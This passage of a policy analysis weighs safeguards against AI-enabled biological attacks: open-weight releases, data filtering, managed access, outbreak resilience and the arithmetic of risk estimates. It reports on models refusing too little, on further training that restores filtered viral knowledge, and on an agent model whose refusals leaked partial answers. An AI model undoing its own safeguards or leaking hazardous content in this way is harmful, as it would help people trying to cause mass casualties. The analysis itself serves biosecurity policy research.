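Switching to an open-weight model would not always require removing safeguards. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by biologists. Models should refuse about three-quarters of these prompts, at least for the general public. The most cautious model refused almost all of those, while even the best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio concludes that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

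That conclusion is a little too strong for the largest models. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would need about 3 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good home computer has. Most users will therefore go through a hosting company, which could check requests and close accounts much as OpenAI or Anthropic does. Governments could require this of hosts in their own countries. But a group with money could rent the hardware directly, and smaller models keep improving.

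AISI treats the gap as advance notice. A government that tests the best closed models today knows roughly what anyone will be able to download in a few months, and can prepare. But most policy takes longer than that. If the gap is still three months when the White House's DNA screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, open-weight models will match the closed models of July 2027, so officials have to plan for abilities they cannot yet measure.

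### The case for keeping the most capable models closed

The safeguards that FRI's experts thought would lower the risk to 0.4% included requiring developers to keep frontier models closed. The experts' estimate no longer applies if an equally capable model can be downloaded, however good the safeguards on closed models are.

Mistakenly releasing a model is also harder to correct than mistakenly delaying one. If a government delays a model that turns out to be harmless, scientists lose some months of use and the developer loses some sales, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. This matters most when evidence is slow to arrive, as it is on whether AI helps people in the laboratory.

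Open-weight models can weaken safeguards on closed ones too. Strict filters lose a company customers, and the company has less reason to accept that loss if the people it turns away can get the same answers elsewhere. OpenAI has reserved the option to adjust its safeguards in that situation.

People can support restrictions without opposing open-weight models in general. A rule could apply only to models that would give people a dangerous ability for the first time, leaving the great majority unrestricted.

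### The case for openness

Scientists have good reasons to want models they can run themselves. Hospitals and companies can keep patient records and unpublished research on their own computers, and a laboratory can adapt a model to its own work. An open-weight model also stays the same, so others can repeat an experiment that used it. A closed model can change, and may stop answering a biologist whose project depends on it. SecureBio found that models' refusal scores changed from one day to the next. Some closed models also refuse many ordinary biology tasks, so open-weight models may be the only practical option for a small firm that cannot get verified access.

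Openness also allows outsiders to check developers' claims. Much of the research on whether safeguards survive tampering needs access to the weights, and government researchers with that access have found serious weaknesses. If only a few companies can study the best models, the public has to trust those companies' account of the danger.

There is also a commercial argument against restricting open-weight models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If American companies could not publish comparable models, customers who want to run their own would turn to Chinese ones. This argument has no bearing on whether the models are safe.

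Enforcement is the biggest difficulty. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one trails it by about three months on Raschka's measure. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore remove the weaker model and leave the stronger one available. A ban on using Chinese models would keep them out of most American businesses, but it would hardly deter someone planning a biological attack. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of Chinese models as showing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

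The United States has some influence before a model's weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a developer needs many of them to train a leading model. But chip controls slow all of a Chinese company's AI work, so they are a blunt way to reduce biological risk.

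China may also restrict open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI that remains secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets this to mean that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims. Policy analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, warned that a change in regulation might be imminent. An epidemic would threaten China as much as any other country, so an agreement limited to biological abilities seems more achievable than a general one about open weights. Without such an agreement, an American restriction would mostly just delay the spread of these abilities, probably not for long.

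### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is the main safeguard that stays with a model after release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without text on dual-use biology, which can be used for both good and harm. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and they scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training meant to restore that knowledge.

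Filtering is therefore far more durable than training a model to refuse, but it can still be reversed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing it would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. Finding the data may be the harder part. A filtered language model might also use dangerous information that a user gives it, even though it never learned that information in training.

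Maiwald and colleagues, who include staff of AISI and SecureBio, trained protein models of five sizes, with viral data either included or filtered out, and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore limited gains mainly on viral proteins, as its supporters hope, and it worked better in larger models.

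Further training restored nearly all of the performance lost to filtering, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models. The experiments measured how well models handle viral proteins, not the models' ability to cause harm, and the researchers trained each model only once. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that policymakers may also need to control access to models or data.

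Removing dangerous material from training can also leave most of a new model's gain in dangerous capability intact, as an example from cybersecurity shows. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would not extend the cyberattack capabilities that are freely available. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the gain from one model to the next (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

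Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking, because a model can be useful for most purposes without knowing much about dangerous viruses, whereas one that writes good software needs most of the knowledge that hacking requires. The protein experiments support this, since models that had not seen a family of viruses did not easily work out its properties from those of other families. Moonshot's example is still encouraging in one respect, because a leading open-weight developer accepted a lower score for the sake of safety. By Moonshot's count, however, a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%.

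Developers could also separate dangerous knowledge instead of deleting it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines such knowledge to a small part of a model, which the developer can then remove. Developers could publish the reduced model and offer the full one to verified scientists. That would spare vaccine researchers the main drawback of filtering.

### Testing and waiting before release

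Moonshot tends to launch a model as an online service before publishing its weights, which leaves time for outside tests. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found the model much worse at hacking than the best American models. On average, it reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

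This shows that governments can test a Chinese model before its weights come out, but the assessment did not cover biology, and neither government had the power to stop the release. Eleven days is enough for written tests but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so testers would have to rely on what they had learned from similar closed models.

A longer delay would help with that. A developer could wait until a closed model of similar ability had been in use for six months, then publish if there was no sign of serious misuse. Or it could wait for a particular defence, such as a law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen. But each developer loses customers while it waits, and the delay adds little safety if a competitor publishes first. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, expects their long-term course to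 depend more on economics than on technical ability. If he is right, a government that wants developers to wait may have to pay them or legally require their competitors to wait too.

### Limits on sensitive data

If a model needs particular data to become dangerous, controlling that data could work even when the model's weights are public. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting pathogen data into tiers by risk. They accept that open data speeds up discovery and lets scientists check each other's work, and would restrict only a narrow subset of newly created data that could give AI models concerning abilities.

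The protein experiments suggest that restricting a small share of the data could have a large effect. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in the second-largest model, leaving out the proteins of viruses that infect humans, only 0.11% of the data, had nearly two-thirds of the effect of leaving out 4.8%. Restricting access to the data would also keep it from people who wanted to add it back to a model, which a filter applied by one developer would not do.

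But controls on new data don't affect the large collections already public. They could also slow the response to an outbreak, when scientists in many countries need to see a new virus's genome within days. Any system of tiers would need an emergency exception and quick decisions about who qualifies. It would work best for data that laboratories produce deliberately, such as detailed measurements of how changes affect a virus, because fewer people need those urgently.

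### Biological AI models

The same problem is more serious for models that help scientists design proteins and genomes, because developers usually publish them. AlphaFold 3 can now reliably model how proteins bind to each other and to other molecules, and scientists use such predictions to design drugs. Other models predict how mutations will change a protein.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools would not need safeguards, since a tool that predicts how crops respond to drought, for example, is of no use to a terrorist. The low figure would matter much less if the most capable tools were the ones with safeguards.

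Two of the best-known models were trained without some viral data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of the open version of ESM3 excluded many viral proteins. Both models then did poorly on virus-related tasks. But researchers restored part of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on viral data, which Chan and colleagues take as evidence that filtering alone is not enough. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such exclusions slow people down without stopping them, and that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill needed to get around them.

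Rules written for chatbots mostly don't cover specialised biology models, which take far less computing power to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of data. The largest model in the protein experiments, with 3 billion parameters and 315 billion training tokens, would therefore have taken about 6 × 10²¹ calculations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many harmless systems. A rule for biology models would have to depend on what a model can do or on its training data.

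Keeping such a model closed may not stop others from matching its abilities for long either. According to NTI, an open-source competitor called Boltz-1 came out six months after AlphaFold 3. University groups can afford to build models of this size, so many more groups could publish one than could publish a frontier chatbot.

The main alternative to publishing a model is managed access, in which scientists use it through a website or another service that the developer controls. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls for governments, companies and charities to fund research on managed access and on screening built into design tools. It also recommends that national institutes evaluate the safeguards that companies propose. Built-in screening works better with managed access, because users may be able to remove the screening from a downloaded tool but not from an online service.

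Some companies are moving towards restricted access for commercial reasons. NTI (2026) reports that a growing number offer biological design through websites, which lets many people use a model without having its weights or data. Anthropic and OpenAI have launched products for the life sciences, and NTI notes that biological data is increasingly proprietary. Restricting access makes misuse easier to control, but it could leave the best tools with scientists whose employers can pay for them. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the models can do, so a government might discover a dangerous ability later than it would have from a published model.

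When SecureBio asked GPT-5.5, acting as an agent, to run biological models in a protein-design project with possible harmful uses, it often refused, although its refusals sometimes contained part of the answer. An open-weight agent running a downloaded biological model would have no service around it to block the request or report the user. Managed access therefore makes most sense for new models that are clearly better than the public ones at work on human viruses. It is too late to restrict older tools this way, because people already have copies.

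## The case for preparing to detect and withstand outbreaks

Safeguards on AI models and DNA orders all have gaps. People can download capable models, some DNA suppliers do not screen orders, and neither safeguard stops someone who already works with a live virus. Some experts therefore want governments to put more money and effort into resilience measures, which make an outbreak easier to detect, contain and survive. These measures work however an attacker obtained the pathogen, and they also help against natural pandemics.

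In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, which does not depend on controlling those models, to become central to managing AI risks in general. 王 reports that Gronvall, who calls DNA screening one tool among many, wants preparations that would help whether the next pandemic is natural or human-made.

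*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, offers the most detailed plan. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the work, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. Her team supports prevention, including rules for AI models, biological data and DNA suppliers. But it assumes that prevention will sometimes fail, and it would also build response systems before a crisis.

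Natural pandemics alone could justify a lot of this spending. COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. If a pandemic that deadly came once every 50 years, it would kill an average of 24,000 Americans a year. At about $8 million per life, the value in Righetti's figures, a programme that prevented 1% of those deaths would be worth about $2 billion a year.

### Noticing an outbreak sooner

Infected people shed genetic material that laboratories can find in sewage, sometimes before many patients have seen a doctor. One sample can cover thousands of people without identifying any of them. American cities and states expanded sewage monitoring during COVID-19, but Sherwood-Randall says in *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI* that the country still lacks a nationwide system. Existing monitoring mostly looks for pathogens on a preset list, so it could miss a synthetic one.

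Metagenomic sequencing, an alternative to testing for specific diseases, reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so that software can look for anything unfamiliar or increasing. It can detect a virus that nobody thought to test for. However, sewage is full of harmless microbes, so finding a rare virus in it takes much more sequencing than a test for one known disease.

Testing travellers can detect a disease as it enters a country. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began collecting nasal swabs from volunteers at some American airports, and it later added wastewater from aircraft. Such a programme detects only diseases that pass through the airports it covers, and it is little help if an outbreak starts within the country.

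Even a slightly earlier warning matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a warning that comes 15 days earlier lets officials act when there are one-eighth as many infections. But a sensitive system also raises false alarms. If 1,000 sites each test weekly and one test in 1,000 gives a false positive, officials will get about one false alarm a week, and they may hesitate when a real alarm comes.

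Sherwood-Randall wants Congress to set minimum standards for how much of the country the system covers and how quickly it detects a threat. A dedicated trust fund would pay for the system over several years and match state spending. It would also release emergency money automatically, so the response would not have to wait for Congress to agree on spending while infections were doubling.

### Holding out until vaccines arrive

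The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. No one had ever developed a vaccine for a new disease so quickly, yet about 300,000 Americans had already died. That is three times the number of deaths FRI used to define a large epidemic. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days, but an outbreak can still grow enormously in that time:

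| Infections double every | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 64 times | about 1 million times |
| 10 days | 8 times | about 1,000 times |
| 20 days | about 3 times | 32 times |

Real outbreaks do not keep growing at the fastest of these rates for 100 days, because people change their behaviour and the virus starts to run out of people to infect. Still, a fast vaccine helps far more if something else has already slowed the spread.

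Good respirators can protect people from the first day of an outbreak because they filter out airborne particles whatever virus the particles carry. A government can therefore buy them without knowing what the next pandemic will be. Stockpiles matter because everyone wants respirators at once when a pandemic starts, as hospitals found in 2020. Workers who keep hospitals, power and water running need them most. Disposable respirators eventually expire, while reusable ones cost more at first but last longer.

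Cleaner indoor air protects people before anyone has noticed an outbreak. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air they recirculate or use ultraviolet light to disable viruses. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to how fast clean air replaces it. Going from one air change an hour to five, the minimum the CDC recommended in 2023, would therefore cut the amount of virus by up to 80%. Cleaner air does much less for two people talking face to face, and upgrading millions of buildings would take years. But owners would get some benefit every winter from fewer colds and less flu.

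Partial measures can be enough to shrink an outbreak when they are combined. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. Masks that halved transmission would bring this down to 1.5, but the outbreak would keep growing. If cleaner air halved it again, each person would infect 0.75 others and the outbreak would shrink.

To get vaccines sooner, Sherwood-Randall's team would develop prototypes for the families of viruses most likely to cause epidemics, then adapt the closest one when a new virus appeared. This would help least against a virus unlike those in any known family, but Kaelber thinks AI cannot yet design one. Major hospitals would have staff and contracts ready for clinical trials, with a national authority to start trials quickly. Companies would also commit laboratories, computing power and factories to an emergency reserve, much as American airlines commit aircraft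 to the military. The plan is modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the government's partnership with industry to produce COVID-19 vaccines, but the agreements would be in place before an emergency.

### Tracing an outbreak to its source

Investigators also need to know whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Governments use this work, called attribution, to learn whether to expect further attacks and whom to hold responsible. The US intelligence community's FELIX programme developed ways to find signs of genetic engineering. The Belfer team proposes making it a permanent service, with a reference library of the signs that different laboratories' methods leave and AI tools for recognising AI-designed organisms.

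COVID-19 shows how hard it can be to trace an outbreak to its source. Nearly seven years after the first cases, people still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. Better genetic tools might not have settled the question, because investigators also need early samples and records, which a government can withhold. A genetic reference library would also be little help in identifying a laboratory whose work was not in it.

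### Would good defences discourage attackers?

Like RAND's analysts, the Belfer team argues that preparedness can deter attacks as well as limit their damage. The team counts the ability to trace an outbreak to the attacker as part of that deterrent.

This argument applies best to attacks by states. In one scenario Sherwood-Randall described to Goldsmith, a country secretly vaccinates its own population, then releases a disease in the United States to stop American forces from deploying before a war. If the forces could keep working through the outbreak, the attack would achieve little. If investigators could trace it, the attacker would also have to fear retaliation.

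A country's defences may not deter someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. That person may know nothing about them, or may think an outbreak that kills a few hundred people is still worth causing. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying biological attacks despite repeated failures. Sherwood-Randall acknowledges that lone individuals are "harder to deter", which is one reason she gives for preparing to respond.

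Some specialists also doubt how well deterrence works against states. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, summarise a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that found deterrence seems to work only weakly in biology and that adversaries' intentions remain unclear. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, think denying attackers success is important but not enough by itself, partly because a country can hide weapons work inside legitimate research. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* goes further and calls genetically engineered weapons nearly impossible to deter because they would be hard to detect and trace.

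A country's defences can also make it bolder, because a government that can protect its population has less to fear from a disease that spreads back across its border. According to Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, the Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its own people while secretly expanding its weapons programme.

Sherwood-Randall also told Goldsmith that the strategy needs all its parts to change an adversary's calculations. If so, the United States could spend heavily for years before it deterred anyone. Saving lives is a much stronger reason to prepare than deterrence, because each measure can reduce deaths without the others, whatever the attacker's motive. The measures would also lower the last factor in Righetti's model, the chance that a virus spreads widely, even if they deterred nobody.

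### AI on the defenders' side

Scharfman and Strahle object that AI speeds up attack more than defence, because software improves quickly while physical defences take time to build. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an August 2025 RAND report that also found that biology favours the attacker. This imbalance is a good reason to start early on the slowest measures, such as cleaner air. It is a weaker reason to reject them, since a respirator or an air filter should work about as well against an AI-designed virus as against a natural one.

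Defenders can use AI too. Kaelber expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before they cause harm, because the tools are rapidly getting better at designing medicines and gene therapies. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* describes AI-designed viruses that overcame resistant bacteria. These viruses could lead to treatments that doctors update as bacteria evolve, but they would not treat a viral pandemic.

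OpenAI has worked with the Trump administration on Rosalind, a version of GPT for biodefence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays August 2026 reporting by the *Washington Post*. A former health official who led the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine now works at the Pentagon on using AI to develop pandemic defences.

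AI can speed up the search for a drug or vaccine more easily than it can speed up testing the product in people, manufacturing it and delivering it. Kapoor and colleagues think people too often observe that clinical trials are the bottleneck without asking how to make them faster. Standing trial networks are one way to speed up trials, and they would make AI's contribution to drug design more valuable.

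AI may also work poorly as an early-warning tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A system that watches for new pathogens would be harder to test, because there are very few real examples.

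### What COVID-19 showed

COVID-19 is the main evidence against relying on response. Governments knew about the virus and had its genome by January 2020, so better sequencing would not have prevented the failures that followed. The Obama administration left its successor a pandemic playbook. The Trump administration received a briefing on it in its first year but later shelved it, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

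A vaccine does not end a disease by itself. An effective measles vaccine has existed for decades, but the United States still lost its measles elimination status in November 2026, as Heckman (2026) reports in *CDC looks to bolster employee morale after U.S. loses measles elimination status*. A country that cannot get enough people to take a familiar vaccine may also struggle to persuade them to take one developed in 100 days.

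Supporters of resilience can answer that these failures show what to fix. Operation Warp Speed succeeded because the government spent heavily and paid companies to start manufacturing before trials had finished. Resilience still requires governments to spend steadily between emergencies, when there is little public pressure to do so.

### American preparedness in 2026

By the end of the Biden administration, the White House had about 30 people working on biosecurity, according to the Jerusalem Post. The Trump administration cut that team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also closed a National Security Council unit for health security and broke up parts of the intelligence and homeland security offices that dealt with biological threats.

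The White House office for pandemic preparedness had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. It had lost its staff by the summer of 2025, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The administration reopened it in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It then had one health official and one biosecurity specialist, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Congress had created the office by law, but that did not keep it staffed, so legislation alone does not guarantee that anyone will do the work.

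The campaign group American Oversight (2026) also lists cancelled vaccine research and delayed grants. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine used mRNA. Developers can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly to a new virus, so losing these projects makes the 100-day target harder to reach.

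There are some signs of rebuilding. The White House says its commitment to reducing biological risks from AI is "clear and ongoing", and it has since issued the new DNA screening policy. The Pentagon has backed a new framework for deterring biological weapons and is preparing to update its biodefence plans, according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. In October HHS was seeking members for the 13-seat board that advises it on biodefence science, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026).

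Funding for 2027 is uncertain. President Trump again asked Congress for large cuts to HHS, but Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to reject them as it did the year before. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) analysed the Senate committee's health bills on 18 November, seven weeks after the budget year began. Late budgets make it hard for agencies to hire people or sign the long contracts that a reserve of factories or a sequencing network needs.

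Even with better funding, no agency would be clearly in charge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) finds that dozens of agencies share responsibility and that detecting and preventing biological threats is not the main job of any of them. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, the Senate's DNA screening bill, would also require the White House to plan how to consolidate this oversight. That would be a modest start on the Belfer team's programme, most of which needs new laws. Goldsmith doubts that Congress will pass them unless a president makes the issue a priority, and he does not expect the current administration to do so.

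## How far combined safeguards lower the estimated probability

Every safeguard misses some attackers, so much of the case for policy depends on using several at once. The best-known estimate, from FRI's first survey, is that a combination of safeguards could lower the yearly risk to 0.4%. That forecast applies to one scenario and assumes stricter policies than any country had adopted by December 2026.

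### The question behind the 0.4%

FRI asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and to forecast the chance of an epidemic in 2028 with and without safeguards. In the 50% case, the median forecast was 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with all of them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the full set also brought the forecast risk close to the 0.3% baseline in the 10% case.

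According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a post about the survey, the experts had to assume that frontier models (the most advanced ones) would be proprietary, with closed weights, and protected against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). They also had to assume that major economies would require companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids to screen both customers and orders.

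Shorter summaries leave out the requirement for closed weights. The abstract mentions only "LLM safeguards and mandatory nucleic acid screening", which sounds much closer to what AI companies already do.

The 0.4% forecast with safeguards applies to the same scenario as the 1.25% forecast, in which half of non-experts can make influenza. A reader of the abstract could also easily conclude, wrongly, that safeguards would cut today's risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, because the abstract gives the 1.5% forecast, adds that AI has already passed the virology test on which that forecast depended, and then gives the 0.4% figure.

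The mistake hardly affects the arithmetic, but it does affect whether the forecast applies to the present. Models passed the virology test in 2025, but nobody has shown that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The 0.4% is therefore a forecast for a world where AI helps non-experts far more than it did in the Active Site trial.

### Nine-tenths or two-thirds

In the 50% scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the 0.3% baseline risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, leaving a risk of 0.4%. The safeguards therefore remove about 89% of the added risk, but only 68% of the total 1.25%, because they don't reduce the baseline. Someone who hears only "89%" may think that the risk is almost gone, when it is still slightly above the baseline.

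| Scenario | Yearly risk | Roughly one in | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 333 | 3.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts, no added safeguards | 1.25% | 80 | 11.8% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% | 250 | 3.9% |

The last column holds the risk constant for ten years, although it will change as AI and the safeguards change. As a rough indication of scale, the safeguards would prevent such an epidemic over a decade in about eight cases out of 100.

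The 89% also depends on treating the 0.3% baseline as the risk without AI, although that baseline already includes some chance that AI would become dangerous by 2028. If the risk without AI were 0.2%, AI would add 1.05 percentage points in this scenario, and the safeguards would remove 81% of that increase.

DNA screening also complicates the calculation because it can stop attackers who never used AI. Suppose it lowered the non-AI risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then account for half of the remaining 0.4% risk, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the risk AI added. The experts' two forecasts are consistent with the non-AI risk either falling to 0.2% or staying at 0.3%.

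Subtracting one median from another can mislead too. Imagine three experts:

- The first puts the risk at 0.1% without safeguards and 0.09% with them.
- The second says 1.25% and 1.2%.
- The third says 5% and 0.4%.

In this example, the median falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as it did in the survey, even though two of the three experts think the safeguards would achieve very little. The survey's real answers were probably less contrived, but the drop between the medians still only illustrates what safeguards might do, and it need not match the reduction that a typical expert expected.

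### How two layers combine

The 0.4% covers all the safeguards together, so by itself it doesn't reveal how much the protections on AI contribute and how much the screening does. Simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true. Let *p* be the share of the added risk that the first safeguard stops, and *q* the share of whatever gets past the first that the second stops. Then

yearly risk = 0.3% + 0.95% × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

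If the first safeguard stops two-thirds of the added risk, the result depends on the second as follows:

| Second safeguard stops | Added risk that remains | Yearly risk | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of what is left | One-ninth | 0.41% | 4.0% |
| One-third of what is left | Two-ninths | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| Nothing | One-third | 0.62% | 6.0% |

The top row almost exactly matches the experts' figure. Two safeguards that each miss a third of cases would therefore be enough to produce the forecast reduction, if their failures were unrelated. But a single safeguard that stopped 89% of the added risk, paired with one that stopped none of it, would produce the same total.

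The second row shows the result when the safeguards tend to fail in the same cases. The most obvious reason they might is that attackers differ. Suppose half of the added risk comes from beginners and half from skilled people. Each safeguard stops 90% of the beginners but only 40% of the skilled people, and within each group the failures are unrelated. Each safeguard then stops 65% of the added risk overall, and 18.5% gets past both (1% of the beginners' share and 36% of the skilled people's). If failures were unrelated across everyone, only about 12% would. The difference arises because the first safeguard removes most of the beginners, so the second faces a more skilled group and stops only 47% of the remaining risk.

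Righetti faced the same problem when he estimated how many people could both make a virus and deal with the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. Someone who manages the laboratory work is probably unusually capable or patient, and so more likely than average to manage the rest. Several of his reviewers raised this point, and one found the two kinds of success "too intertwined" to estimate separately. Another objected that a good scientist "may be terrible at operational security issues". If the second reviewer is right, the two kinds of success are less closely linked, and adding a second safeguard lowers the probability by more.

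AI can also link the failures of the two layers. A model without safeguards might help with planning as well as biology, so a person who gets past the first layer could be better prepared for the second. The two layers can also depend on the same institution. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test DNA screeners and houses the government's centre for testing AI models, so a budget cut there could weaken both layers.

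One safeguard can make another more effective if companies share what they know. If an AI company reports a worrying user, someone is more likely to look closely at that person's DNA order. DNA screening would then work better against people who got past the AI company's safeguards than against everyone else.

### Righetti's six factors

The formulas above treat "added risk" as a single quantity. Righetti's lone-wolf model multiplies separate factors instead, so it shows where each policy acts. He estimates them for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. The factors are:

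- **A**, the number of people in the group who could afford the equipment;
- **L**, the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory;
- **O**, the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as DNA screening and the police;
- **R**, the share who would try in a given year;
- **E**, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
- **D**, the number of deaths if it does.

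D turns the yearly chance of an epidemic into expected deaths.

His summary tables label O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his text defines it as the share who succeed. His central estimates imply that about 98,000 people today could make a virus and get past the obstacles if O is the share who succeed, or about 233,000 if it is the share who are stopped. He reports 89,000, so he must have used the definition in the text. He thinks people with doctorates are the least likely to be caught, partly because they have more believable reasons for ordering DNA, but a reader who took the label literally would conclude that they are the most likely.

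The next table shows his central estimates for today and for his main AI scenario, where an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees can make a virus. The last row is the product of the first five factors.

| Factor | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.05%, rising to 1% |
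| O | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| E | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12%, rising to 0.23% | 0.03%, rising to 0.69% | 0.005%, rising to 0.21% |

The totals are 0.15% today and 1.13% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from his simulations. About three-quarters of today's risk comes from people with doctorates, though they are by far the smallest group. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase comes from the other two groups, largely because his scenario gives the biggest boost to people without doctorates. If AI mostly helps people who are already skilled, as several biosecurity specialists expect, the increase would be smaller and harder for safeguards to stop.

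A less obvious assumption is that more people would try. Righetti doubles R for the two less-trained groups because knowing that AI improves their chances may make people more willing. Without that change, the total would reach only 0.68%, so the doubling accounts for nearly half of the increase. At least one of his reviewers considered raising R but decided it was too speculative. Trials can measure L but could not settle whether R would rise.

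O stays the same in the AI scenario even though AI now helps with planning. He reasons that more people of ordinary ability would get as far as having a virus, which lowers the average, and that AI's help roughly offsets this. His text also mentions adjusting O to 50% for less-trained people, but his calculations use 26%. At 50%, the same multiplication gives a risk of almost 2% in the AI scenario, so an uncertain judgement about practical obstacles can change the estimate as much as a whole layer of safeguards.

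### What each policy changes

Both of Righetti's AI scenarios are "pre-mitigation", meaning they leave out any new safeguards. He wanted to help officials judge how much safeguards would be worth. He writes that safeguards could lower the risk significantly, and that classifiers, data filtering and controlled access to models may already be available. The figures below are illustrations based on his central estimates, and they assume halvings to make the comparison easy.

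| Assumed effect of policy | Factor | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguards | – | 1.13% |
| Safeguards on AI halve its boost to laboratory success | L | 0.66% |
| DNA screening halves success against practical obstacles | O | 0.56% |
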